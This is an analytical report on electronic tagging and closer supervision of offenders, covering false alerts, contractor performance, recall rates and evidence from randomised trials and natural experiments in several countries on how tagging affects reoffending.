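The alert figures cover only people whose equipment is connected to the system. The prison and probation service counts someone as unmonitored if they have an active order but no tag, or if their tag has been disconnected for 14 days or more, for instance because they have not charged it. It treats this group as its most urgent performance problem. The National Audit Office found that it could not reliably tell which cases needed action, how long people had gone unmonitored, or whether they had reoffended in the meantime.

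The 8,900 cases under review in March 2026 were only a starting point, because some were expired orders that staff had left open by mistake, and the total excluded people with disconnected tags, who still counted in the monitored caseload. The ministry published a new annex on monitoring status in July, according to Solicitor News.

The service considers it tolerable for up to 15 percent of people with active orders to be unmonitored. Civil Service World reported that the ministry counted about 5,450 unmonitored people in July, which appears to be more than 15 percent. At the end of June, 27,847 people had equipment assigned to them. The unmonitored share would be 16 percent if none of the 5,450 were in that group, and 20 percent if all of them were but their tags had stopped transmitting. The true share should lie between the two if both counts cover the same set of orders.

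Some of these people were waiting for Serco, which had 7,000 overdue visits to fit, check or remove tags in October 2024, five months after it took over. The backlog fell below 400 the next month, but the Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates still found problems at the start of orders in an inspection published in October 2026. The inspection covered how police respond to bail breaches and how probation staff use tags as part of sentences and after prison. EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026) reports that inspectors judged 55 percent of GPS and radio-frequency tags to have been fitted promptly. It also cites a Guardian report about an abuse survivor whose former partner left prison without the GPS tag she had been promised.

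Serco met its 95 percent target for fitting visits to adults in February 2026, but only 62 percent of those visited that month ended up with a tag. An order counts towards the target if Serco makes two attempts by midnight on the day after it receives the order, even if nobody is home. The target also excludes delays before the order arrives, which matter to a victim just as much as a late visit.

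The consequences for public safety are unclear. The prison and probation service reviews serious offences by people on probation for links to tagging failures, and it told the auditors that it had found no increase. This is mildly reassuring, but a review of only the most serious crimes would miss a burglary or an unreported, unwelcome visit to a former partner.

### American alert records

Federal courts in the United States have a similar gap in their records. Between 2018 and 2022, they required location monitoring for about a quarter of the people they released before trial. Officers must immediately investigate "key alerts", which can indicate non-compliance but can also come from a lost GPS or phone connection. Many of these alerts arrive outside working hours.

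The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed the chiefs of all 93 federal pretrial districts and received 79 replies. GAO's *Pretrial Supervision* (2023) lists equipment connection errors among the difficulties they reported. It also found that the courts' central administration did not fully collect data on what caused the alerts, or measure how long officers spent investigating them. About 92 percent of the people on monitoring had no new criminal charge while under supervision, so few alerts can have had anything to do with a new crime. Because there was no comparison group, the figure does not show that monitoring prevented new charges.

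GAO recommended that the courts record the cause of each alert and look for patterns. In December 2025, more than two years later, all four of its recommendations were still open. The courts were waiting for a new case management system, due to reach every district in 2027. In the new system, officers will have to choose a finding from a fixed list after each tamper alert:

- tampering, which an officer has verified
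- something the wearer did unintentionally or for a good reason, such as damaging the strap by accident or needing medical care
- something an officer did
- a cause in the surroundings
- a different violation, such as moving the equipment without permission

This is nearly enough to calculate the positive predictive value of tamper alerts. The courts plan to extend it to other kinds of key alert later. They are understandably wary of giving overworked officers more data entry, but one reason for the workload is that nobody has the data to show which alerts could safely be dropped.

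University of Chicago researchers who studied alerts from Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, found that more than 80 percent were bogus. If that rate held, an officer who assumed that every alert was bogus would be right at least four times in five, but would miss any real violations among the rest. Los Angeles County, where faulty tags produced many false alarms, also had a problem with staff ignoring alarms, Prison Legal News reported.

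Engineers and doctors call this alert fatigue. People who receive many useless warnings start to respond slowly, superficially or not at all. This can be a reasonable response to unreliable alerts, though it is often described as carelessness. Checking an alert is worthwhile if the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm that a response would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking. As the share of false alerts rises, that chance falls and fewer alerts are worth checking. Ordering staff to take every alert seriously does not reduce the share of false alerts.

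No one in England routinely collects officials' response times, so nobody can check whether police and probation officers slow down as the number of breach packs grows. Some hints come from the National Audit Office. Probation staff told its auditors that responses to breaches were often late or did not happen, and that breach packs were long and hard to interpret. The auditors also found that officials had little confidence in the supplier's data. But probation was short of about 2,200 full-time staff in March 2026, which would slow responses even if every alert were correct.

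### Why innocent wearers and dangerous ones both lose out

A stricter threshold on a single sensor catches more violations but accuses more innocent people, and a laxer one does the reverse. This trade-off no longer holds when the people who respond to alerts can't keep up. A system can then miss more violations and also accuse more innocent people, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose officials receive 400 breach reports a week and have time to investigate 100 properly. Twenty of the 400 concern someone doing something dangerous, such as approaching a former partner. Another 180 are real but trivial violations, and the remaining 200 are false. If officials choose cases without regard to severity, they will on average investigate 50 reports in which the wearer did nothing wrong, 45 trivial violations and 5 dangerous cases, and miss the other 15 dangerous cases.

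Doubling the staff would raise the number of dangerous cases officials reach to 10, but it would also double the number of innocent people under investigation to 100. Removing the 200 false reports before they arrived would let the original staff reach the same 10 dangerous cases without investigating any innocent wearers. If they could also put the dangerous cases first, they would reach all 20 and have time left over.

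The example simplifies only a little by assuming that officials choose at random. Police do know some names and have discretion over how to respond. But when the National Audit Office visited a police force, it saw long unmonitored periods among high-risk offenders alongside short gaps and breaches with technical causes, and found that officials often appeared to treat them all alike.

People who cooperate with monitoring are also exposed to more false alerts than people who evade it. Someone who lets Serco in to fit the tag, charges it every night and stays within range produces a steady stream of readings, and some of these will be wrong. Serco must tell officials when it fails to fit a tag, and a tag that goes silent should trigger an alert, but after that there are no further readings to review.

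Delay also harms both innocent wearers and people at risk from a wearer. Serco's breach packs took 20 hours or less on average in February 2026, well inside the contract's limit of 29 to 53 hours. Even 20 hours may be far too long when someone is in danger. The delay also makes innocence harder to prove, because the wearer has to explain where he was the previous evening, and by then a faulty base unit may be working again.

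An innocent person can also suffer without going to court. A police visit at night wakes the children and alerts the neighbours, and someone on court bail risks arrest based on the pack. Officials may well log the matter as "no further action", which doesn't reflect the harm.

### Pursuing fewer breaches

The Metropolitan Police in London is reducing enforcement against people who breach their tag conditions, citing stretched resources and the early release of prisoners, according to Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*. The ministry expects the Sentencing Act to lead to about 4,200 more bail breaches a year that require a police response and end in custody, including some that involve tags. Police chiefs estimate that the growth in tagging costs about £20 million a year, and forces have received no extra money for it.

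There is a good case for this policy. Police told the National Audit Office that courts often release people on the same bail conditions after a breach, so an arrest takes hours of an officer's time and changes nothing. The auditors could not check how often this happens, because the ministry and the courts do not routinely analyse it. If the police are right, they lose little by not arresting a wearer who is late because of a missed bus, and the wearer avoids a night in a cell.

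Deciding what counts as minor is difficult. A radio-frequency tag shows that a man was out for 25 minutes but not whether he was at the corner shop or outside his victim's house. Duration is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger. A better rule would combine the length of the absence with the reason for the curfew and, where the person wears a GPS tag, with where he went. It is also unsatisfactory for a court to impose a condition that the police have decided not to enforce. Wearers who find out will reasonably conclude that 15 minutes don't matter, while the others will keep worrying about every short delay on the way home.

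Cutting enforcement at the end of the process also doesn't reduce the earlier work, because Serco still reviews the alert, prepares the pack and sends it. The prison and probation service plans to remove some notifications. It has also considered letting the monitoring service deal with minor breaches itself, which would save more time but give a contractor more power over wearers.

Another plan is to warn wearers almost as soon as they appear to break a condition, so they can correct it. This could help with both false and real alerts, because a man in the bath could move closer to the base unit, and a man with a flat battery could charge it. Developers paused work on the prototype until June 2026, and the service had not set a date for introducing it.

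### Where the records favour monitoring

Serco's performance has improved a great deal. Between August 2024 and July 2025 it sent fewer than half of its breach notifications on time in most months. The service then agreed an improvement plan with the company. From November 2025 it measured Serco against all 14 indicators in the contract, with lower targets until February 2026. By March 2026 Serco was meeting every target in full.

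| Indicator | November 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling officials that a tag could not be fitted | 68% | 96% |
| Resolving non-compliance events | 72% | 95% |
| Telling officials about non-compliance on time | 90% | 98% |
| Responding to service requests on time | 70% | 96% |

These figures come from the prison and probation service, and the National Audit Office did not audit them, but they are still good evidence that penalties and close supervision can make a contractor faster. Wearers gain too, since late visits had affected the removal of tags as much as their fitting. None of the 14 indicators covers whether a reported breach actually happened, so a contractor could meet every target and still be wrong about half the people it reported.

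The strongest evidence that location records are useful comes from a scheme that doesn't depend on alerts, the compulsory trail monitoring of people released after sentences for theft, burglary or robbery. Software compares their location records with the places where such crimes occurred. The police get a lead if a wearer was near a burglary when it happened, and can rule him out if he was on the other side of town. The ministry's evaluation estimated that the scheme led to 16,000 fewer arrests, largely of people who would have been suspects because of their criminal records.

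The errors that make alerts unreliable affect this use of the data much less. Officers start from a reported crime instead of searching through data from thousands of ordinary evenings for something suspicious. Ruling a person out also usually takes very little precision, as with the Indiana man whom police wrongly suspected of stalking.

Placing someone near a crime is weaker evidence. On a busy high street, several tagged people may have been within 30 metres of a theft, along with hundreds of people who wear no tag and whose movements the police cannot look up. An officer who forgets the people without tags will overrate the match. The 16,000 avoided arrests are an estimate, which depends on how freely the police would otherwise have arrested people with records for theft. Still, the tag did some good for anyone who would otherwise have been arrested, and no one had to decide what an alert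 meant.

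## Randomised trials of closer supervision, and what they show about technical violations

To measure how much crime close supervision prevents, we need to know what the same people would have done without it. Comparing closely supervised people with everyone else gives the wrong answer, because officials watch the people they worry about most. Suppose that, without tags, half of the people a probation officer worries about would reoffend within a year, against 30 percent of everyone else, and that a tag cuts reoffending by a fifth. If the officer tags everyone they worry about, 40 percent of the tagged people reoffend and 30 percent of the others do, so the tag appears to increase reoffending even though it reduces it.

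Selection can also make a programme look more effective than it is. *Community Service versus Electronic Monitoring*, by Killias, Gilliéron and colleagues, describes an English evaluation of home detention curfew. Prisoners released early on a tag in 1999 had far fewer reconvictions than prisoners who applied that year and were turned down. But the tagged prisoners had about as many reconvictions as similar prisoners released a few months earlier, before the scheme existed. Governors had picked the safer prisoners, and the tag made little visible difference to reconvictions.

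Random assignment decides by lottery who gets closer supervision, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start. But their behaviour is not measured equally, because people under closer supervision are checked more often and officials will find out more of what they do.

### Three American trials

The largest trial ran from 1986 to 1991 in 14 places across nine US states. Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner of the RAND Corporation randomly assigned about 2,000 adults to intensive supervision or a comparison group and followed them for a year. The participants were mostly men in their late twenties and early thirties with long criminal records, but the trial excluded anyone with a current conviction for violence (Petersilia 1993, *Evaluating Intensive Supervision Probation/Parole*). Twelve sites gave closer supervision to people already on probation (a sentence served in the community)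 or parole (supervision after prison). The other two tried to use it in place of prison.

Each site designed its own package, but all included weekly contact with an officer, unannounced drug tests and strict enforcement of the rules. Sites could add curfews or electronic monitoring to these measures, so the trial can't isolate the effect of a tag. On average, people under intensive supervision met an officer 5.8 times a month, compared with 1.6 times for people under routine supervision.

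Two later trials took place in Philadelphia, where the probation department used a statistical forecast to sort people by their risk of committing a serious crime. The first tested less supervision for low-risk people. In *Low-intensity community supervision for low-risk offenders*, Barnes, Ahlman and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,559 people, with an average age of about 41, to the standard schedule of monthly office visits or to one visit every six months. In practice, the standard group came in 4.5 times a year and the reduced group 2.4 times. Officers supervising the reduced group had an average of 323 active cases, compared with 135 for those supervising the standard group.

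The city then tried supervising high-risk people more closely. Between May 2010 and April 2011, it randomly assigned 832 men to either regular probation or an intensive regime. The model had predicted that all of them would commit a serious offence within two years. Men in the intensive regime had weekly office visits, monthly drug tests and home visits, and officers were to apply zero tolerance for rule-breaking. Neither the men nor their officers knew about the trial, according to *Intensive Supervision Probation*, an entry in CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme evaluations.

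The table gives results after one year.

| Trial | Outcome | More supervision | Less supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 14 sites | Any arrest | 37% | 33% |
| | Technical violation | 65% | 38% |
| | Returned to prison | 24% | 15% |
| Philadelphia, high risk | Any new charge | 40.5% | 41.6% |
| | Hearing for a technical violation | 29% | 12.4% |
| | Absconded | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| | Jailed for any reason | 67.6% | 55.3% |
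| Philadelphia, low risk | Any new charge | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| | Serious new charge | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| | Jailed for any reason | 16.5% | 15.0% |

In the two trials that increased supervision, officials recorded many more technical violations and sent more people to jail or prison, but new crimes did not fall. Halving the number of visits for low-risk people did not noticeably raise crime.

RAND's published averages for intensive supervision cover all 14 sites, but its averages for the comparison groups cover only the eight sites where those groups got routine supervision. The other six sites include three in Georgia, where the comparison group saw officers about as often as the intensive group did. A simple average over the eight sites gives arrest rates of 36 percent for intensive supervision and 29 percent for routine supervision, technical violation rates of 61 and 43 percent, and return-to-prison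 rates of 20.5 and 14.5 percent. The published averages therefore overstate the gap in technical violations, at 27 points instead of 18, but the pattern is the same.

The link between technical violations and the extra prisoners was clearest in Houston, where 81 percent of parolees under intensive supervision committed a technical violation, compared with 33 percent under routine parole. The state sent 21 percent of the intensive group back to prison for such violations, against 4 percent of the others. Arrests were about the same in both groups. Across the 12 sites that added supervision to probation or parole, the extra custody helped raise the cost to $7,200 a person for the year, compared with $4,700 for routine supervision.

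The exception is Ventura County in California, where 32 percent of the intensive group were arrested, against 53 percent of the comparison group, while technical violations were about equal. Even if closer supervision did nothing, there would be roughly a 30 percent chance that at least one of 14 sites would show a statistically significant success. But the difference in Ventura is large, and officers there supervised even the comparison group more closely than in most places. This result is the best evidence in the trial that surveillance can reduce crime, though nobody seems to have established what Ventura did differently.

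The Philadelphia trials' finding of "no difference" is less conclusive than it sounds. Given sampling error, the high-risk trial is compatible with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points in new charges to a rise of nearly six. The low-risk trial compared two very light regimes, and 17.8 percent of the people assigned to fewer visits were ineligible and stayed under standard supervision, which reduced the difference between the groups. Its result is also compatible with a rise of almost five points in new charges among people seen less often. Barnes and colleagues warn against extending their finding to larger differences in supervision, such as 12 visits a year against two. They also note that only two officers ran the low-intensity caseloads, so the officers' personalities may have affected the outcome.

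### Detection without deterrence

Doleac and LaForest (2022) explain that supervision, like a tag, is meant to deter people and keep them out of risky situations. The RAND trial included a small check on whether people perceived the threat. In interviews in Contra Costa County, California, people under intensive supervision thought they were more likely than people on routine probation to be caught for a violation, especially one involving drugs, and expected harsher treatment. Yet 29 percent of them were arrested during the year, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group.

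Petersilia told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that most participants were addicted and that this kind of rational approach did not keep them from crime. That is plausible, since officers judged about half the participants to be drug dependent. Another possibility is that people understood the system and became more careful about appointments but not about burglary. Drug tests and appointments make an officer much more likely to discover drug use or a missed meeting, but they hardly change the chance that police will solve a burglary.

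There is a serious objection to reading the arrest figures as evidence of failure. Arrests depend both on how many crimes people commit and on how often they get caught. If *c* is the average number of crimes per person and *d* the chance that a crime leads to an arrest, then arrests per person are

*A* = *cd*

If closer supervision raised *d*, the chance that a crime leads to arrest, by 20 percent while arrests stayed level, then crime fell by about 17 percent and the supervision worked. Petersilia raises this possibility, and Ventura's chief probation officer told the Los Angeles Times that intensive supervision can reveal delinquency that routine supervision misses.

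Hyatt and Barnes (2015), in *Intensive community supervision for high risk offenders does little to reduce crime*, looked for signs that closer supervision was exposing crimes sooner. If it had been, the high-risk men under the intensive regime should have been arrested for the first time earlier. The curves showing how long the men in each group went before an arrest were almost identical, for crime overall and for each type of crime.

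This isn't conclusive, because the curves would also match if crime fell by exactly enough to offset a rise in detection. But it is hard to believe that the two cancelled out all through the year, and for theft, drugs and violence alike. Officers also probably didn't have time to detect much more crime, since meetings with an officer took less than two hours a month in the RAND trial.

### Warning signs or by-products of being watched

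One defence of strict enforcement is that technical violations are warning signs. A man who stops turning up, or starts drinking again, may be about to commit a new crime, and locking him up in time prevents it. On this account, the extra prison time in Houston is a benefit. The rival account is that violations are largely by-products of supervision. People given more rules and checked more often will break more rules and get caught more often, whatever else they are doing.

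If violations are warning signs, people who commit them should be arrested more often later, and a programme that punishes violations should see less crime than one that doesn't. If they are by-products, violations should rise with the number of checks while crime stays about the same.

Petersilia and Turner found few significant correlations in California and Texas between the number of technical violations a person had and the number of arrests. This is evidence against the view that violations are a warning sign of crime, but it is weaker than it might seem. Some people who broke the rules were jailed for it, which kept them from committing crimes such as burglary during that time. Enforcement could therefore have hidden a real link between violations and crime.

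Comparing the randomised groups avoids this problem. If locking up rule-breakers prevents crime, the group with more rule-breakers locked up should have fewer new arrests. In both the RAND trial and the high-risk Philadelphia trial, officials put noticeably more of the intensive group in custody, but that group did not have fewer new arrests or charges than the comparison group. Custody should have reduced new arrests somewhat just by taking people off the streets, so either the stays were too short to matter or the men offended slightly more while they were free.

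The absconding figures from Philadelphia illustrate how supervision can generate violations by itself. The department treated a person as a possible absconder after two consecutive unexcused missed appointments. A man who misses 5 percent of his appointments at random has about a 3 percent chance of missing two in a row during a year of monthly appointments, and about an 11 percent chance if the appointments are weekly, with no change in his behaviour. The 5 percent is invented and real absences cluster, but the relative gap in this calculation is bigger than the one the trial found. So the higher absconding rate need not mean that weekly visits drove anyone into hiding, though they may have driven some people to do so.

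Washington State provided a rough test of the policy itself. The legislature barred prison as a punishment for technical violations, capped the penalty at 60 days in jail, and stopped officials from imposing the same conditions on everyone. Officials believed that fewer people went back into custody and that arrests for new crimes stayed about level. This fits the by-product account, but the evidence is weak because nobody had formally studied the change when Petersilia reported it.

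The two accounts can both be partly true. Missed appointments might predict crime even if a week in jail does nothing to prevent it, and jail may make things worse by causing someone to lose a job. Violations also should not all be treated alike. The trials grouped missed meetings, failed drug tests and broken curfews together, and none measured the effect of a rule such as staying away from a former partner's street. Breaking that rule is much closer to the harm the court is trying to prevent. The evidence against imprisoning people for missed appointments is fairly good, but it gives no reason to ignore someone who goes to a victim's home.

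Closer supervision can also be combined with services. At the California and Texas sites, recidivism was 10 to 20 percent lower among people who took part in more activities such as counselling, work or community service. Participation was in effect voluntary, so these people may have been more motivated to begin with. The Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority's *Fidelity to the Intensive Supervision Probation with Services Model* cites research that found a 17 percent reduction from intensive supervision with services, and rates such programmes above surveillance alone. Trials of swift, certain punishment, such as Hawaii's HOPE programme, test another way of using the same checks.

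### A Swiss trial of tags

None of these trials tested tags on their own, but Killias and colleagues did in the Swiss canton of Vaud, starting in 2000. They randomly assigned 240 people with prison sentences of up to three months to either home curfew with a radio-frequency tag or community service. All were suitable for both, and most had been convicted of traffic offences such as drunk driving. The tagged group could go out to work but had to stay home during evenings and weekends. The community service group worked in places such as hospitals and care homes.

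Taking part was legally voluntary, since anyone could insist on going to prison instead, but very few did. At the Oregon site in the RAND trial, by contrast, a quarter of the people eligible to swap prison for intensive supervision refused. Because of prison crowding there, a one-year sentence rarely lasted a year, while the supervision would have. So people do sometimes choose prison when it would end sooner.

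Over three years, 23 percent of the tagged group had a new conviction, against 31 percent of the community service group. With about 116 people in each group, this eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 19-point fall to a three-point rise in the reconviction rate.

Killias and colleagues also compared only those who had completed their sentence. The gap in reconviction then widened to 21 percent in the tagged group against 31 percent in the other, with a *p*-value of 0.08, which they treated as marginally significant. This comparison is less reliable because it leaves out nine people from the tagged group and only one from the other. The percentages imply that about four of the nine had new convictions. Leaving out people who failed on a tag makes tagging look better, and random assignment is meant to prevent this kind of sorting.

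Most of the ten people who failed did so because they broke the rules, though some had new arrests. Killias and colleagues presume that more people failed on tags because tags catch more violations. The numbers are too small to be strong evidence, but the difference is in the same direction as in the American trials.

Killias and colleagues also asked participants by post about crimes that the authorities might not have discovered. Of the 119 who replied, 41 percent in each group admitted at least one new offence, with the tagged group's figure adjusted down for its longer follow-up. Fewer of the tagged group reported drunk driving, 17 percent against 29 percent, but this difference was not significant either. Survey answers don't depend on police catching anyone, so the identical totals suggest that the tag did not reduce offending in general. It may have reduced drunk driving, which police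 detect relatively often.

Tax records from 2004 offer some support for the idea that tags preserve family ties. In the tagged group 41 percent were married, against 28 percent in the other group, although the tagged group had started out slightly less likely to be married. The difference is borderline, and a study that checks many outcomes should be expected to produce one or two borderline results by chance. Killias and colleagues suggest that evenings at home helped relationships, or that the tag kept people away from other offenders. Philadelphia's probation clients, by contrast, often waited for hours alongside others on probation.

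The Swiss trial compared tagging with community service. It is reasonable evidence that a tag does no worse for people like its participants, most of whom had stable homes and a conviction for drunk driving or something similar. It doesn't show whether a tag works better than leaving people alone. A trial in Hampshire, England, was designed to test that. Between June 2013 and November 2014, police offered tags to men leaving Winchester prison, and a random draw determined which of the volunteers got one, so even good results would apply only to men who wanted a tag. College of Policing's *Project START* lists a target of 250 men and a completed final report, but doesn't summarise the findings.

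No randomised trial of tagging appears to have been published since 2020, so the best evidence on tags comes from other kinds of study. One of these suggests that tags do not always increase violations. ADR UK's *Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* found that offenders in England and Wales whose community sentence included a radio-frequency tag breached their conditions less often than a matched group without one (7 percent against 16 percent). They were also more likely to complete the other parts of their sentence. A curfew gives some people a routine that makes it easier to keep appointments. But courts tend to tag people with a settled address, and matching may not have removed that advantage.

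How far the supervision trials apply to tags depends on what a tag adds. If a man gets home late on 5 percent of nights, an officer who checks at curfew time on two random nights a month will catch him about once a year, while a tag will record about 18 late returns a year. The by-product effect should therefore be larger with tags than with visits, unless the authorities ignore small infractions or the tag makes the man more punctual. The English result suggests that at least one of these sometimes happens.

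### Prison admissions and recalls

People imprisoned for technical violations take up a good deal of prison space on both sides of the Atlantic, but the official figures make it hard to say how much. *Confined and Costly*, a 2019 survey by the CSG Justice Center, the research arm of the Council of State Governments, found that 45 percent of admissions to US state prisons followed a violation of probation or parole. That figure includes people who committed new crimes, and the Center cautions that separating them from technical violators is often difficult, even in states that collect the data.

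The latest survey, done in 2024, has data up to 2023. On any given day that year, one in five people in state prison was there for violating supervision, according to the National Institute of Corrections. CSG Justice Center's *Supervision Violations and Their Impact on Incarceration* reports that in 14 states such admissions fell sharply in 2021 and were still 30 to 62 percent below their 2018 level two years later. The pandemic changed policing, courts and crime at the same time, so it is hard to tell from this fall whether locking up rule-breakers prevents crime.

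Tags can explain only a small part of these totals. Criminal courts and corrections agencies had about 150,000 people on electronic monitoring in 2021, some of them awaiting trial, when several million Americans were on probation or parole. The CSG Justice Center gives missed appointments and failed drug tests as examples of technical violations, and officers can detect both without a tag.

England and Wales have a more precise count of recalls, in which people released on licence, meaning under conditions, are returned to prison for breaking those conditions. There were 13,193 recalls between January and March 2026, up 31 percent in a year, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026). There were 12,338 in the following quarter.

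In the first quarter of 2026, 2,891 of the people recalled, or 22 percent, faced a further charge, according to the prison charity Pact (2026). In the same quarter of 2016, 2,384 of the 5,185 people recalled did. So recalls involving a new charge rose by about a fifth over ten years, while recalls without one nearly quadrupled, from 2,801 to 10,302. Some of the people without a charge will have done something alarming that police could not prove or were still investigating. But dangerous behaviour short of a charge is unlikely to have grown almost fourfold while recalls with a charge rose by only a fifth. Changes in the rules and in how officials apply them are a likelier explanation.

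Pact also calculates that there were 101.6 recalls for every 100 releases, up from 19 in the spring of 2012. The rate can exceed 100 because the ministry's count of releases excludes people released after a recall, as the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) explains. Someone recalled twice adds two recalls but only one release, so a rate above 100 does not mean that everyone who leaves prison goes back.

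One reason for the rise is that the law now puts more people at risk of recall. Until 2015, prisoners serving sentences under 12 months left with no conditions. Since then they have had a probation officer and at least seven standard conditions. *Does offender supervision reduce reoffending?* (Gehrsitz, 2025) describes a study that compares people released shortly before and after the change to test whether this supervision prevents crime. The study had no results to report in April 2025.

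Recalls began rising well before most tags arrived. The rate had reached 29 per 100 releases by early 2016, more than two years before satellite tags came into use nationally. Tags could have contributed to the growth since then, but only to a limited extent. Even if officials recalled a third of the 10,290 prison leavers on tags every quarter purely for tag violations, an extraordinary rate, that would be about 3,400 recalls, or a third of those made without a further charge. The real share is probably much lower, but it can't be calculated from the breach records because most lack an outcome.

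## Natural experiments: tags in place of prison and tags in place of freedom

Few courts would choose between a tag and prison at random, but many give each case to whichever judge is on duty, and some judges are much keener on tags than others. A man arrested on Tuesday may be sent home with an ankle tag, while a very similar man arrested a week later goes to prison. Economists call accidents like this natural experiments, and most of the good evidence on tags and reoffending comes from them.

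### How the luck of the draw can replace a trial

Suppose chance sends 100 similar defendants to each of two judges. One judge tags 30 and imprisons 70. The other tags 10 and imprisons 90. Over the next two years 40 of the first judge's defendants reoffend, and 42 of the second's. The two groups were alike at the start, so the difference presumably comes from the judges. If the judges differed only in that one tagged 20 more people, those 20 tags stopped two people from reoffending, and the effect of a tag is

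difference in reoffending ÷ difference in share tagged = −0.02 ÷ 0.20 = −0.10

or a fall of 10 percentage points. Economists call this the method of instrumental variables. It works only if:

- chance decides which judge a person gets
- the judges differ a good deal in how often they use tags, since dividing by a tiny difference turns noise into a large effect
- the judge affects later crime only by choosing between tag and prison, and not, for instance, by also giving shorter sentences
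- the stricter judge never tags someone whom the keener one would imprison

Researchers can check the first two conditions in court records. They can test the others only in part.

The result applies only to the 20 people on whom the judges disagree. Both judges would tag the 10 safest defendants and imprison another 70, so the data don't show how a tag would affect those 70. A government that wants to tag people whom every judge now imprisons can't rely on this kind of estimate.

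Researchers can use a change in the law the same way they use differences between judges. Tags may become available on a certain date, reach some courts years before others, or be open only to people with sentences of a certain length. Researchers compare outcomes for people on either side of the dividing line, then divide the difference by the difference in tagging rates, as before. They also have to rule out the effects of anything else that changed at the same line.

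### Judges in Argentina and Australia

The best-known study, Di Tella and Schargrodsky's *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (2013), followed men under 40 whom the Province of Buenos Aires released between 1998 and 2007. Judges there take turns on duty for a week or two, in an order set by lottery. Most detainees were still waiting for a verdict. Some judges thought it wrong to keep unconvicted people in overcrowded and violent prisons, and tagged some detainees instead. Others thought that people the police had caught in the act were probably guilty, and never used tags. Only 100 of the 293 judges ever used them.

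The prison service let the researchers copy its records only by hand, so they compared the 386 tagged men with 1,140 similar former prisoners. Over an average of just under three years after release, 22 percent of the former prisoners went back into detention for a new crime, compared with 13 percent of the tagged men. Estimates based on the judges put the reduction at 11 to 16 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error. For an estimate of 13 points, in the middle of that range, the margin runs from about two points to 24.

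Judges may have simply chosen safer men to tag. If so, the men whom tag-using judges sent to prison should have reoffended more than the men whose judges never used tags. The two groups reoffended at almost the same rate, 22.1 and 22.8 percent. This check is weaker than it looks, because even the judges who used tags gave them to under 3 percent of their defendants, and removing so few people would hardly change the rate among the rest. The charges are better evidence that the tagged men were not obviously a low-risk group, since 58 percent were charged with aggravated robbery and 8 percent with homicide.

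A tag is also much easier to escape than a prison. Of the 386 tagged men, 66 (17 percent) broke the device and fled, and police later caught 18 of them for new crimes. No one in the prison sample escaped. In 2008 a man who had escaped from his tag killed a family of four, and the province suspended the programme. Di Tella and Schargrodsky still estimate the net benefit of a tag at $18,460 per person, after subtracting $5,436 for crimes by escapees. But their calculation values the average crime at $340 in material losses, which omits nearly all the harm of a murder.

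In Sydney, court administrators rotate judges among courtrooms according to staffing and caseload, and defendants cannot choose their judge. Williams and Weatherburn (2022), in *Can Electronic Monitoring Reduce Reoffending?*, used this rotation to study non-violent offenders in New South Wales. Compared with prison, a tag lowered the chance of reoffending by 22 percentage points five years after sentencing and by 11 points after ten years, and the total number of offences over ten years was 40 percent lower. The follow-up is counted from sentencing, when the prisoners were locked up and the tagged group was not, so if anything the comparison favours prison.

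In principle, prison is the right comparison, because a judge there first decided whether the crime deserved custody, and for how long, and only then whether the offender could serve the time at home. But a judge who liked tags might have ordered custody more readily, knowing that the offender need not go to prison. That judge's custody cases would have included people who were less likely to reoffend anyway, and their good behaviour would be mistaken for an effect of tagging.

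According to Williams and Weatherburn's 2019 working paper, tagged offenders also had to work or look for work, get counselling for drug or drink problems, take random tests and receive home visits. Their officers had smaller caseloads than usual. In prison such programmes were optional, and only people serving more than six months could take them. So the 22 points measure the combined effect of a tag and an active probation service. The working paper also estimated that reoffending within two years fell from 64 to 21 percent among offenders under 30, a drop so large that it is hard to take at face value.

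In 2007 a new unit took over the programme, assessed offenders with much more suspicion and added unannounced visits, and judges almost entirely stopped using tags.

### Reforms in France and the Nordic countries

French courts began using tags in four places in 2000 and 2001, and courts elsewhere followed over the next few years. Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey (2016), in *Better at Home than in Prison?*, used this uneven spread to compare tags with short prison sentences. Replacing the whole prison sentence with a tag lowered reconviction within five years by 6 to 7 percentage points, or 9 to 11 percent. These figures imply that about 65 percent of the group would have been reconvicted after prison, and that well over half were reconvicted even with a tag.

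Norway introduced tags gradually between 2008 and 2011. In *Better out than in?*, Andersen and Telle estimate that tagging cut reoffending within two years by about 15 percent. This is a relative fall, so it is smaller in percentage points and closer to the French result than it sounds. They also found about 0.3 fewer offences per person in the first year, although their earlier version, *Electronic monitoring and recidivism* (2016), had found no effect on how often people reoffended. In that version they warned that reoffending had moved erratically before the reform, which makes it harder to say what would have happened without tags.

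A 1997 Swedish law let people throughout the country serve sentences of up to three months on a tag. Grenet, Grönqvist and Niknami (2024), in *The Effects of Electronic Monitoring on Offenders and their Families*, compared people who qualified with people whose sentences were slightly too long, before and after the reform. Those who could choose a tag reoffended less and worked more, and their children did better at school and earned more as young adults. Grenet and colleagues think this is mainly because offenders stayed connected to the labour market, and they calculate that the social benefits were about seven times the savings on prisons.

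The Danish evidence concerns money and work more than crime. Andersen and Andersen (2014), in *Effect of Electronic Monitoring on Social Welfare Dependence*, used national registers to compare tagged people with prisoners and concluded that tags harmed offenders' later lives less than prison did. This fits the Swedish account, but it doesn't show that tagged Danes committed fewer crimes.

### Tags at the end of a prison sentence

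In England and Wales, 24 percent of people released on home detention curfew between 2000 and 2006 reoffended within a year, against 51 percent of other prisoners with sentences of similar length. These raw figures don't isolate the effect of the curfew because, as in 1999, the prison service had picked the safer prisoners, who were older and had about half as many previous offences.

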